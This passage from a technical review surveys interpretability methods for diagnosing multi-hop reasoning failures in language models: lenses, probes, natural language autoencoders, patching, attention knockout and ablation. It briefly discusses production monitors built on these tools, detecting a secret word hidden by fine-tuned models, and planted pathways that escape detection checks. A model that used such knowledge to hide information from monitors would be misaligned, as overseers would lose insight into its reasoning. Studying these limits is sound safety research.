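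Brauer and colleagues used the lens in this way on the atomic-number sums. When DeepSeek V3 answered correctly with ten dots before the answer, the first number was most readable at the first few dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both numbers were still readable but the sum was not. They conclude that the model retrieved the facts but failed to add them. The stronger evidence for this is that both numbers were readable. The missing sum is weak evidence by itself, because a sum that dominated the last layers would normally have become the answer.

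Information can be present even when a reading fails to find it. Without the dots, the two numbers were only weakly readable even when the model gave the right sum, which presumably required them. One reason is that the lens decodes every layer as if it used the final layer's format. If layer 10 represents Luke along one direction and later layers convert that into the direction that the output step maps to "Luke", a reading at layer 10 will miss the name. A reading may also fail because a name spans several tokens or because the information is at a position the researcher did not check.

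### The Jacobian lens

In 2026 Anthropic introduced the *Jacobian lens*, which tries to correct for the change of format. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the method. It measures how a small change to the state at layer $l$ would alter the final state at the same position and at all later ones, then averages the result over a thousand prompts:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{l,\,t}}\right], \quad t' \geq t$$

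The reading is then $\text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{norm}(J_l h_l))$. This is the logit lens when $J_l$ is the identity matrix. The averaging is meant to isolate the words that a state generally leads the model to write, immediately or later, rather than the state's effect in one prompt.

In Anthropic's tests, the two lenses agreed closely in the last several layers, while the Jacobian lens gave readable results in earlier layers. Its readings were mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. The older *tuned lens*, which trains a translation for each layer to match the model's final output, tended to show the answer rather than the intermediate steps, which is a serious defect when looking for a bridge entity.

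In other tests, the Jacobian lens has had little or no advantage over the logit lens. On DeepSeek V3, Brauer and colleagues found that both lenses located the two numbers and their sum at the same layers and positions, and that their accuracy was within two points. *J-Lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, though these models are tiny by current standards. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a refinement called the J++ lens, which groups similar states, fits a separate matrix to each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. In their preliminary tests, it found intermediate reasoning variables more reliably.

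Lenses of this kind miss information that the model uses but doesn't put in a form it could say. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage in the correct tense, but the word "past" never appeared in the Jacobian lens. The word did appear over the same passage when the model was asked when the events took place.

### Linear probes

A *linear probe* can search for information that has no single word attached to it. The researcher collects hidden states, labels each with the fact of interest, and trains a classifier:

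$$\hat{y} = \text{softmax}(W h_l + b)$$

The logit lens uses the model's own fixed matrix, whereas a probe learns $W$ and $b$ from the labels. Jin and colleagues, for example, trained probes to predict, from the state at each program line, which word that line's chain leads back to. With two chains, guessing gives 50% accuracy, and they counted a line as readable when the probe reached 75%.

A linear probe's accuracy on its training examples is almost no evidence that the hidden states encode the information. A hidden state in Qwen3-8B has 4,096 entries, and a linear probe with that many inputs can usually fit any two-way labelling of up to 4,097 examples, including a random one. Researchers therefore test probes on new examples, preferably with new names, and compare them with probes trained on shuffled labels or on the hidden states of an untrained network. A low score is also inconclusive,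 because the information may be present in a form that a linear probe can't separate.

A probe that passes these tests shows that the information is available, but the model may not use it. Training fits the probe to the direction in the vector that best predicts the label, but later layers may not use that direction. If a head's value matrix maps that direction to zero, the head copies none of the information, however accurate the probe is. The information may also appear only after the layers that could have used it, or at a position that no later head attends to.

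In Anthropic's Jacobian lens experiments, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. They split the model's internal vector for each item into two parts. The first was built from a few of the lens's word directions and held a median of 6–7% of the variance, and the second was the remainder. When they replaced the first part with another item's, that item entered the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. When they replaced the remainder instead, rescaled to the same size, this happened in 5% of trials. A probe could probably identify the item from the remainder too, but the remainder had almost no effect on what the model named. It may matter for other tasks.

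### Translating activity into text

Newer tools describe a hidden state in sentences. Some insert the state into a prompt and ask a model to interpret it. *Activation oracles* are models trained to answer questions about states, using cases where the researchers know the right answer from the context. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the need for known answers. In their method, one copy of the model, the *verbaliser*, turns a state $h$ into a description $z$. Another, the *reconstructor*, tries to recover the state from the description alone. Training reduces the average error

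$$\| h - \text{reconstructor}(z) \|^2$$

The autoencoders they evaluated scored 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than always predicting the average state and 1 is perfect.

This objective does not require the description to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions often got the theme right and the details wrong, such as naming a king whom the text never mentions. This is a problem when the detail of interest is the name of a bridge entity. Training starts from summaries written by Claude, and *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* tested the effect of using implausible summaries instead. The resulting autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B reconstructed states almost as well as a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. A good reconstruction score is therefore poor evidence that a description is accurate.

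The tools do recover real information, however. A common objection, called *text inversion*, is that the verbaliser may just reproduce the text the model was reading and add its own guesses. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this with models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word, "moon", "ship" or "snow". All three versions of a model received the same prompt, but their descriptions differed and named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Qwen3-8B was better at identifying hidden attributes of a text, such as an essay writer's native language, from descriptions of a few of its own states than from the text itself.

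For multi-hop questions, text inversion is harder to rule out. If a state encodes only the question "What is the capital of Hamlet's country?", the verbaliser may supply "Denmark" from its own knowledge, even if the model under study never retrieved it. These autoencoders also typically read a single middle-to-late layer, so they can't show the order of the hops. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues more broadly that the checks so far show that some internal state tracks a given difference between prompts, but not how the model's behaviour arises from it.

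Anthropic is nevertheless investing in such tools. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving more tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors built on these tools in production, but its interpretability team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The work is urgent partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar move away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

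Some researchers still pursue complete accounts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Understanding a neuron is still not enough to explain why a model failed a particular two-hop question.

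## Testing causes by changing activations and attention

To find out whether an internal state caused a wrong answer, researchers change that state, run the rest of the computation and see whether the answer changes. These experiments provide causal evidence that attention maps and probes lack. They can still mislead, because the change may have unintended effects or the model may compensate for it.

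### Activation patching

*Activation patching* replaces an internal state in one run of the model with the corresponding state from another run. The two runs use prompts that differ in one relation. For example, the original prompt might be "Adam's brother is Ben. Ben's brother is Carl. Carl's brother is Dan. Therefore, Dan is Adam's", which the model continues with "brother". Changing the second "brother" to "father" makes Dan the brother of Adam's father, so the right answer becomes "uncle". The prompts need the same number of tokens so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other.

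The researcher runs both prompts and saves the residual stream at every layer and position. They then rerun the altered prompt, but replace the state at one layer and position with the corresponding state from the original prompt. The remaining layers run on the replaced state. If the answer moves back towards "brother", the restored state carried information about the changed relation in a form that later layers could use.

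The usual measure compares *logits*, the scores that the output step turns into probabilities. Let $D$ be the logit of "brother" minus the logit of "uncle". Then

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{altered}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{altered}}}$$

where "clean" refers to the original prompt. If $D$ is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the altered run and 1 after patching, recovery is $(1 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.5$. Here the model prefers "brother" again, because $D$ is positive. With values of 2, −4 and −1, recovery would also be 0.5, but the model would still answer "uncle".

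*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends measuring a patch's effect by the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers, rather than by the probability of the right answer. A head that raises both logits equally doesn't change the difference, so researchers won't mistake it for one that helps choose between the answers. Researchers who use probability can also miss components that make the right answer less likely.

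The direction of a patch determines what it tests. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that putting a clean state into the altered run tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer, while putting an altered state into the clean run tests whether the clean one was necessary. If two positions hold copies of the same relation and either is enough, restoring one copy in the altered run will bring the answer back, but altering only one in the clean run will leave the answer unchanged.

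### Tracing a relation through the layers

Repeating the patch at every layer and position gives a map of where the information travels. The three-layer transformer described earlier makes the idea concrete. Its prompt could be "Emma Luke, Luke Paul, Mark Adam, Emma", where the answer is Paul. Changing Emma's father to Mark changes the answer to Adam. Changing Luke's father from Paul to Noah changes it to Noah. If the model follows one hop per layer, restoring single states should give these recoveries:

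| Changed fact | Restored position | Before layer 1 | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emma's father | Changed name | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Emma's father | Final position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Luke's father | Changed name | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Luke's father | Final position | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first fact reaches the final position in layer 2 and the second in layer 3, which is the order of the hops.

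Maps of real models are less clear. Curth and colleagues patched family stories in which every relation was originally "brother" or "sister". In pretrained models, information about a changed relation generally left its original position in earlier layers when the story had more hops. It also began to reach the final position earlier, but this pattern disappeared in stories with more varied relations. High recovery at the changed word can mean either that the information has not moved yet or that the final position reads it directly from there in a later layer. The maps also take a lot of computation, since testing each relation in a five-hop story of 50 tokens requires 8,000 runs of a 32-layer model.

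A model can use the information at a position even when patching that position leads to little recovery. In versions of GPT-2 Large that Curth and colleagues fine-tuned on the stories, restoring "brother" in a story altered to say "uncle" was much less effective than the reverse. These models attended more to "uncle", so information about it had already spread to later tokens, and patching a single position didn't remove it from them.

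For facts stored in the weights, researchers can measure the bridge entity and the final answer separately. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-2 Large to name the head of state of the football coach Fernando Santos's country of citizenship, then replaced Santos with Lionel Messi. Across 100 such cases, the heads that mainly restored the bridge entity tended to be in earlier layers than those that mainly restored the answer, although many heads contributed to both. A variant of this method, *back-patching*, copies a state from a later layer into an earlier one.

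### Attention knockout

Whereas patching tests what a state contains, *attention knockout* tests whether a prediction depends on one position attending to another. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, using single-hop prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". They blocked attention from the final position to the subject, "Beats Music", in a window of neighbouring layers. In the middle and upper layers, this reduced the probability of the predicted answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, had its greatest effect in earlier layers, where it reduced the probability by 35–45%. The experiments used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which are now very old models.

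Geva and colleagues blocked a connection by setting its score to $-\infty$ before the softmax. Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, the position gets no weight, and the softmax divides its share among the positions that remain. Zeroing the weight after the softmax removes the same contribution but leaves the other weights as they were:

| | Blocked position | Second position | Third position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
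| Original weights | 60% | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Masked before the softmax | 0% | 75% | 25% | 100% |
| Zeroed after the softmax | 0% | 30% | 10% | 40% |

The two methods differ only by this rescaling, as *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026) shows algebraically. If the blocked position held a share $w$ of the attention, masking multiplies every other weight by $1/(1-w)$. Masking a position with 5% of the attention raises the other weights by about 5%, but masking an attention sink with 90% raises them tenfold, and any change in the answer could then come from the amplified positions instead of the lost one. Zeroing avoids this but reduces the head's total attention, which may also be abnormal for the model.

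In *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried both approaches on a robot-control model, but they zeroed the value vectors instead of the weights, which removes the same contribution. They chose two tokens that together received 5.4% of the attention among the model's action tokens. Masking them raised the robot's success rate by 3.2 percentage points and zeroing raised it by 2.8, but neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. The formula predicts that the two methods will agree for such a small share of attention, so this result doesn't show that the choice between masking and zeroing is harmless for a sink.

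A knockout can also fail because information takes another route. If a model has already copied Luke's name to the comma after it, blocking attention to "Luke" still lets the model read the name from the comma. Researchers therefore often block several layers at once, as *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) does for a small model trained on symbolic multi-step reasoning. In *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), blocking attention to a name over four layers had an effect that blocking any single layer did not, because the model read the name redundantly in several of them. Blocking more layers cuts off more routes but makes it harder to tell where the transfer happened.

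Most knockout experiments use questions that the model answers correctly, so they show what correct answers depend on. To explain a failure, researchers can block the suspected wrong route and check whether the answer improves. *Back to the Question* (2026) does this for a vision-language model misled by irrelevant images. It counts both the wrong answers a knockout corrects and the right answers it makes wrong. If only the corrections were counted, a knockout that scrambles the model's answers could look like a repair.

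### Head ablation and random controls

*Head ablation* removes a head's contribution at every position it writes to. Researchers set the head's output to zero, or replace it with the head's average output or its output on another prompt. They also use ablation to repair models, by removing heads that push written reasoning towards errors.

Removing enough heads will damage any model, whatever those heads do. A drop in multi-hop accuracy therefore means little unless removing the same number of other heads does less harm. The other heads should come from the same layers, because layers differ in how much the model depends on them. *Thought Anchors* (2025) removed 128, 256 or 512 heads that focus on particular sentences in written reasoning. These heads were more common in late layers, so the control removed as many random heads from each layer as the main test did. At 512 heads, some late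 layers had too few other heads, so the two sets had to overlap.

One random set of heads isn't enough as a control. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) compared chosen sets of 100 heads in a vision-language model with many layer-matched random sets. When they forced heads to attend to one part of an image, the scores of individual random sets ranged from −0.34 to +0.84, so a chosen set could look very good or useless depending on which random set it was compared with. No chosen set convincingly beat its random controls. When they instead stopped heads from attending to the image at all, the two best sets reduced the probability of the right answer by about 0.12, while 250 random sets had almost no effect on average. The number of random sets also limits how strong the evidence can be. With 20 random sets, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21,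 or about 0.048, even if the chosen set beats all of them.

Ablation is also hard to interpret when the model already does badly. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), models answering without written reasoning got only 13–29% of long-context questions right before the researchers removed any heads, which left little room for a further drop. This seriously limits the use of ablation for studying long chains, where accuracy is low. Removing a fixed set of heads may also miss some of the relevant ones. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) found that different heads retrieve information at different stages of writing an answer to a multi-hop question.

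### Patched states the model would never produce

A full patch inserts a state that the model produced on a different prompt. Together with the rest of the altered run, this state may give later layers a combination of inputs that no ordinary prompt would produce. The risk is greater when adding random noise or enlarging a state many times. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) showed that many common interventions push states outside their natural range, which can activate hidden circuits. The model may then give the expected answer by a process it never normally uses.

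In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted pathways in four language models to test whether researchers would notice them. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could influence the answer after an intervention. Checking whether a patched state looked unusual did not reveal them. In a task that required choosing "he" or "she", patches that succeeded through a planted pathway were closer to natural states than patches that succeeded in the normal way.

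In unmodified models, Liu and Chen reran successful full patches while keeping later neurons within their natural ranges, and found none that depended heavily on neurons outside those ranges. However, this check detected at most 2.6% of cases in which a planted pathway used an unnatural combination of individually normal neuron values.

The danger is greater when an algorithm searches for the change that best produces the desired answer. On the pronoun task, 81–100% of such an algorithm's successes relied on the planted pathways, except when the changes were built to keep every neuron in range. Copying a whole state unchanged from a closely matched prompt therefore gives better evidence than using an optimised change.

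### Backup components

Sometimes removing an important head has little effect because other heads compensate. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes how this happens when GPT-2 Small has to choose which of two names completes a sentence. Some heads copy the right name to the final position. If researchers remove them, backup heads attend more to that name and copy it instead, while heads that normally suppress the name attend to it less. Two suppressing heads account for 39% of the compensation.

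If a head contributes 3 points to the logit difference and other heads make up 2 of them when it is ablated, the measured effect is only 1 point. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation in models of various sizes and families, although it was rarely complete. A small effect is therefore weak evidence that a head is unimportant. Ablating the head together with those likely to compensate for it is a better test. For heads that act directly on the answer, measuring what they add directly to the output avoids the problem.

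### Failures that drop out of the sample

The recovery formula is undefined if a model gives the same answer with the same confidence to both prompts, because the denominator is then zero. Curth and colleagues therefore kept only stories where changing a relation changed the model's answer, whether or not either answer was right. This is sensible for tracing information, but the resulting map omits an important kind of failure, in which the model does not use one of the hops. For example, it might answer "brother" whether Ben's relation to Carl is "brother" or "father".

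Suppose changing a relation changes the model's answer in 90 of 100 two-hop stories but only 25 of 100 five-hop stories. The five-hop map then describes only the 25 stories in which the relation had enough influence to change the answer. A difference between the maps might come from the number of hops or from this selection of stories. Researchers can show the extent of the selection by reporting how many stories they excluded at each length. To study the failure directly, they can also patch states from a similar question that the model answered correctly into the failed run.

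### Several circuits for the same answer

A group of components can change a model's answer even if other groups could change it too. In his essay for Goodfire, Cammarata described a riddle about *The Lion King* where removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer from "Scar" to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons left it 91% confident in "Scar". The November 2026 study *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* examined how much such a demonstration proves, using smaller models and its own groups of 12 neurons. The study could test every subset of a group because 12 neurons have only 4,096 subsets.

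One of its two-hop questions was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The bridge entity is Simba and the answer is Scar. The experiment copied the activations of 12 selected neurons from a run on the first-hop question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", into the run on the full question. In 26 of 32 cases across three models, the model then began its answer with the bridge entity. Copying the activations of 12 random neurons instead never changed the answer.

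Changing the model's preference seldom required the whole group of neurons. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that made the model prefer "Simba" had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma 3 1B and eight in Llama 3.2 1B. In eight cases, a single neuron was enough. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the model's preference, either of two subsets with no neurons in common was also enough. This was more common when the model had been less sure of its original answer, though the researchers chose the confidence cut-off after seeing some of the data.

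The groups of neurons had similar effects on rephrased versions of the same question but little effect on other chains. A typical group shifted the logit difference by 1.5 to 1.9 times its original size on its own chain, compared with 0.09 to 0.18 times on another chain. A group that explains one failure may therefore not explain another, even when both questions have two hops. The experiments covered small models and few chains, and each group is minimal only within the 12 neurons selected, so the results don't identify the models' complete circuits.

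The study also found that the usual comparison with random neurons is not a sufficient control. In Qwen3-0.6B, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from questions about other countries also had almost no effect. These neurons had nearly the same values on every question, so the model's preference depended on them even though they apparently carried no information about the particular country. A multi-hop experiment also needs this second control, with values taken from another reasoning chain.

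### Can "too little attention" explain a failure?

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested one version of this explanation. Average attention to a token falls steeply with distance, and they suggested that *function tokens*, such as articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, might help carry information over long distances. They added a constant to these tokens' scores before the softmax, in every layer and head, which raised attention to them by 16–24% at the strongest setting.

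Of the four models, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B showed no reliable change, and Llama 3.2 3B seemed to get worse, though that result comes from only two random seeds. OPT-1.3B improved at short distances and got worse at longer ones, for a net effect of about zero.

Dangal and Shakya confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens, which weakens the test because the missing benefit matters most at 40 to 90 tokens. They added 2 to a token's score, which multiplies its weight by about 7.4 before the softmax rescales it, so the measured rise is also surprisingly small.

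They also argue that the rate at which attention falls doesn't predict how well a model retrieves facts, because OPT-1.3B retrieved facts better than Llama 3.2 1B. But attention fell more slowly in OPT, so this comparison fits the explanation they reject. Both models did better as the target fact moved further away, which is better evidence against that explanation, although the spacing between facts changed at the same time.

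Kadir and Sonntag provide stronger evidence that the amount of attention is a poor guide to its importance. The 100 heads that attended most to the image were no more necessary than random heads. Low average attention to a relation is therefore a weak explanation for a multi-hop failure. Neither study tested whether a few particular heads attend to the wrong relation, so that remains possible.

Even low attention from the right head may be a symptom of an earlier error. If layer 2 of the three-layer transformer retrieves Mark instead of Luke, the head in layer 3 will give Paul's position little weight. Forcing the head to attend there would produce the right answer, even though the fault lies in layer 2. Restoring Luke's representation before layer 3, without forcing the head's attention, would show which layer is at fault. If the head then attends to Paul's position, its attention was working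 properly.

The same problem affects Chapra and colleagues' suggestion that relationships blend together in the attention pattern. To support it, they would need to find heads that separate the relevant agents in successful runs but not in failed ones. Correcting those heads' attention should then repair more failures than an equally large change to random heads in the same layers. Patching should also show that the information reaching the heads was correct.

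## Losing track of relations stated in the prompt

A model can answer with a name from an irrelevant chain of relations even when the prompt states every relation it needs. Guo and colleagues showed this in Meta's Llama 2 7B with two-hop problems about families, places, languages, time zones and biology. A biology problem, for example, stated the genus of a species and the family of that genus, then asked for the species' family. The model could solve such problems when the prompt contained no other chains. Adding one distractor chain on the same topic halved the probability the model gave to the right answer, whatever the topic.

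Suppose the prompt gives Emma's father as Luke, Luke's father as Paul, Mark's father as Adam and Adam's father as Noah, then asks for Emma's grandfather. Emma's chain ends with Paul, the right answer, and the distractor chain ends with Noah. Llama 2 gave the right end about the same probability as each wrong end, so it was guessing among the ends. With one distractor chain, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo 7B behaved much like Llama 2. With several, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 did better and OLMo did worse.

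Much more training on general text doesn't reliably remove the problem. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one to two trillion tokens each. In one test, the prompt stated three people's birth years, then stated that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three. The models had to give the birth year of someone in the second group, so guessing among the three years would score 33%. With nothing else in the prompt, the 8-billion-parameter transformers scored about 50%, and all the other models scored within five points of 33%. Most of the larger transformers' advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu spread 500 tokens of unrelated text between the statements. Even with the extra text, these transformers almost never missed a birth year that the prompt stated directly.

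These were base models, trained only to predict text. Commercial models can do far better. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, got a perfect score on three-hop lookup tables.

### How a small transformer learns to guess

Guo and colleagues looked inside their three-layer transformer during training to see how a model could come to guess among the ends of the chains. Each prompt contained five chains with newly assigned names. Over about the first 400 training steps, the model slowly learned to pick one of the five ends at random. After about 800 steps, its accuracy jumped, and it soon answered almost every question correctly.

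The guessing method works by cancellation. In the shortened prompt "Emma Luke, Luke Paul, Mark Adam, Adam Noah, Emma", each pair has a first name and a second name. In layer 2, each second name's position attends equally to all the first names so far and copies a blend of them. In layer 3, the final position attends equally to all the second names. Each second name raises its own score as a possible answer and lowers the scores of the first names before it.

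Luke is the second name in one pair and the first name in another, so his score goes up once and then down repeatedly. Paul is only a second name, so his score only goes up. At step 400, the information copied from an end entity raised that entity's score by about 7 and lowered the scores of earlier bridge entities by about 1.6, so it takes several later names to offset the increase in a bridge entity's score. The method eliminates Luke and Adam but can't distinguish Paul from Noah, because it never compares the Emma at the end of the prompt with the Emma in the first pair.

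The method that replaces it is the one-hop-per-layer lookup described earlier, which Guo and colleagues call the *sequential query* mechanism. To study why this appears so suddenly, they built a model with only three parameters, one for each step of the lookup:

$$w_1 = \frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+N}, \quad w_2 = \frac{e^{\beta w_1}}{e^{\beta w_1}+2N}, \quad w_3 = \frac{e^{\gamma w_1 w_2}}{e^{\gamma w_1 w_2}+2N}$$

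Here $w_1$ is the attention that attaches the tags in layer 1, $w_2$ is the attention to the bridge in layer 2, and $w_3$ is the attention to the answer in layer 3. Training adjusts $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and $N$ grows with the length of the prompt.

The steps depend on one another. If $N$ is 10 and all three parameters start at zero, $w_1$ is 1/11 and $w_2$ is 1/21. Raising $\gamma$ by 1 then adds only 0.004 to the exponent in $w_3$, so there is almost no training signal for improving the last step. Once $w_1$ and $w_2$ are close to 1, the same change adds almost 1.

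In simulations, the three-parameter model made no progress for about 1,000 steps and then improved suddenly. It cannot guess among the ends, and it lacked the full transformer's slow early improvement. This supports the view that guessing produced the early gains and the sequential query produced the jump.

### How much of this carries over to Llama 2

Guo and colleagues reasoned that Llama 2 was stuck at the guessing stage and that a little training could move it to the sequential query. The sequential query works with any number of distractor chains because it only matches names. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for 1,000 steps on 1,000 prompts, each with the relevant chain and one distractor chain. The fine-tuned model also gave the right answer a high probability when the prompt contained the relevant chain and four distractor chains.

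The result confirms their prediction about behaviour but not the circuit. They measured only the probabilities of Llama 2's answers and did not examine its attention before or after fine-tuning. Other circuits would pass the same test. In the doubling method, for instance, the model would copy Emma's name from Luke's position to Paul's, then find Paul from the final position by matching Emma directly. This method also works with any number of distractor chains. Equal probabilities for the ends also do not show that Llama 2 reached them by cancellation.

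*Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs* (Ni, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) traced circuits in Vicuna-33B, a large but now old model. Its tasks usually combined a lookup in the prompt with a relation the model had to know. For example, if Mary has a dog and John has an apple, then Mary has a kind of animal. In several classes of attention heads, attention to the expected position was 38–84% lower on the hardest tasks than on the easiest, but in two other classes it was higher.

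When Ni and colleagues forced heads from the weakened classes to put all their attention on the expected position, Vicuna's accuracy rose to around that of Llama 3 70B, a model twice its size. Part of this gain came from supplying the correct position. If the last position is forced to attend to "dog", for example, the model only has to name the category. But accuracy also rose, by less, when they replaced a head's attention with the best-matching pattern from elsewhere in Vicuna, so some heads were already attending to the right place, but the heads that needed the information were not. Forcing random heads in the same way would show whether the gain depends on which heads are chosen.

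### Matching by position and matching by name

A head can find a relation by its position in the prompt or by its content. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues, 2026) calls a head *positional* if its attention stays on the same positions when the tokens are shuffled, and *symbolic* if its attention follows the tokens to their new positions. In Guo and colleagues' small transformer, layer 1 finds the neighbouring name by position, while layers 2 and 3 match names.

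Urrutia and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer with one head per layer on two tasks of one to four hops. In the number task, each number is the distance to jump back, and the path continues until it reaches a letter. In the letter task, the second letter of each pair matches the first letter of an earlier pair, so in "C2 DC GD" the path runs from GD to DC to C2. The model reached its best accuracy on either task only after its heads had become clearly positional or clearly symbolic. The letter task needed only symbolic heads, while the number task needed positional heads to make the jumps and symbolic heads to preserve the result through the remaining layers.

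On the number task, the trained model worked from the answer towards the question. In "K 1 1", both numbers point one place back. An early layer copies K to the first 1, and a later layer copies it from there to the last 1, where the model produces the answer. The model learned one-hop problems first, then two, three and four hops, as more positional heads formed. On the letter task, it learned all four lengths at nearly the same time because they all depended on a late-forming symbolic head in the final layer.

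Longer inputs should affect the two kinds of head differently. Many models encode position by rotating each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, a method called *RoPE* (rotary position embedding). In the simplest case, with one speed of rotation, a positional head has to tell $n$ positions apart by their angles on a circle. Some of those angles must be within $2\pi/n$ of each other. The gap between the head's highest and second-highest scores, which Urrutia and colleagues call the *discrepancy*, is then at most about

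$$1 - \cos\frac{2\pi}{n} \approx \frac{2\pi^2}{n^2}$$

A symbolic head has to separate only the symbols in its alphabet. If neighbouring symbols are an angle $\omega$ apart and each position adds a small rotation $\theta$, the bound is $1 - \cos(\omega - n\theta)$. With eight letters and rotation speeds taken from the trained models, the bounds are:

| Input length | Positional head | Symbolic head |
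|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.13 |

The bounds apply to idealised single heads, but the trained models behaved similarly. Urrutia and colleagues lengthened the inputs by adding symbols that the correct path never visits. Accuracy on the letter task stayed above 90% up to a length of 850, about 53 times the training length, but the model barely generalised to longer inputs on the number task.

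Commercial models showed the same difference on one-hop versions of the tasks. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 all scored below 10% on the number task and above 65% on the letter task at a length of 100. This test can't show which heads the models used, and counting back many places is hard for other reasons too.

Relations such as "Luke's father is Paul" resemble the letter task, since a model can use Luke's name to find the statement. But models also use the order in which the statements appear, so a longer list of relations does more harm than it would if they relied on names alone.

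### How a model ties an attribute to an entity

*Binding* is the process by which a model ties an entity to an attribute so that it can later use one to find the other. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied it in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They patched the residual stream at the final position from one prompt into another, choosing the prompts so that different retrieval methods would lead to different answers. The following pair shows the design:

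- **Original prompt:** Emma likes tea, Luke likes jam, Paul likes figs, Mark likes rice. What does Mark like?
- **Source of the patched state:** Luke likes tea, Emma likes figs, Paul likes jam, Mark likes rice. What does Emma like?

If the patched state means "the second statement", the model should answer "jam". This is the *positional* mechanism. If the state means "whatever Emma likes", the model should answer "tea", which is the *lexical* mechanism. If the state points directly to the word "figs", the model should answer "figs". Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this the *reflexive* mechanism. Models need it for questions such as "Who likes rice?" A token cannot attend to later tokens, so the state at "Mark", which comes before "rice", cannot encode that word.

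The models mixed all three mechanisms. In a test on Gemma 2 2B with 20 statements, the positional mechanism dominated for the first and last statements but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle, where its signal was blurred and often led to a nearby statement. A formula combining the three mechanisms reproduced the model's answer probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A version using only position scored 0.44, worse than assuming that all the answers were equally likely.

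This account predicts that a model given a long list of relations will sometimes answer with a name from a neighbouring statement, most often in the middle of the list. In a multi-hop question, the model could then mistake that name for the bridge entity. Filler text makes the error more likely. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues added 10,000 tokens of it, the lexical mechanism weakened, and the positional signal almost disappeared for statements in the first half of the prompt, except the first statement.

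### Relations that change

Some prompts state a relation and later change it. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used prompts that describe the contents of seven boxes, then give instructions to put an object into a box, remove one or move one. Using linear probes on CodeLlama 13B, they found no sign that the model updates a record of all the boxes as it processes the prompt. At the last token before the answer, probes for which box held each object were less than 30% accurate on the objects mentioned, where chance was about 12%. Probes for whether an object was in the box the question asked about were nearly 90% accurate, where chance was 50%. The model seems to gather the relevant information only after the prompt specifies which box the question is about.

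For PUT, the model used attention heads to bind the new object to its box, much as it did for the opening description. For REMOVE, it instead attached a removal tag to the object itself, wherever the object was, which made the model less likely to name that object later. Erasing the tag at the object's name in the instruction brought the object back into the answer, but making the same change at the box number did not.

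In the original tests, each object appeared in only one box, so this shortcut gave the right answer. Tang and colleagues worked out where it should fail and wrote 300 prompts for each case. The table shows how often the model wrongly left out the object:

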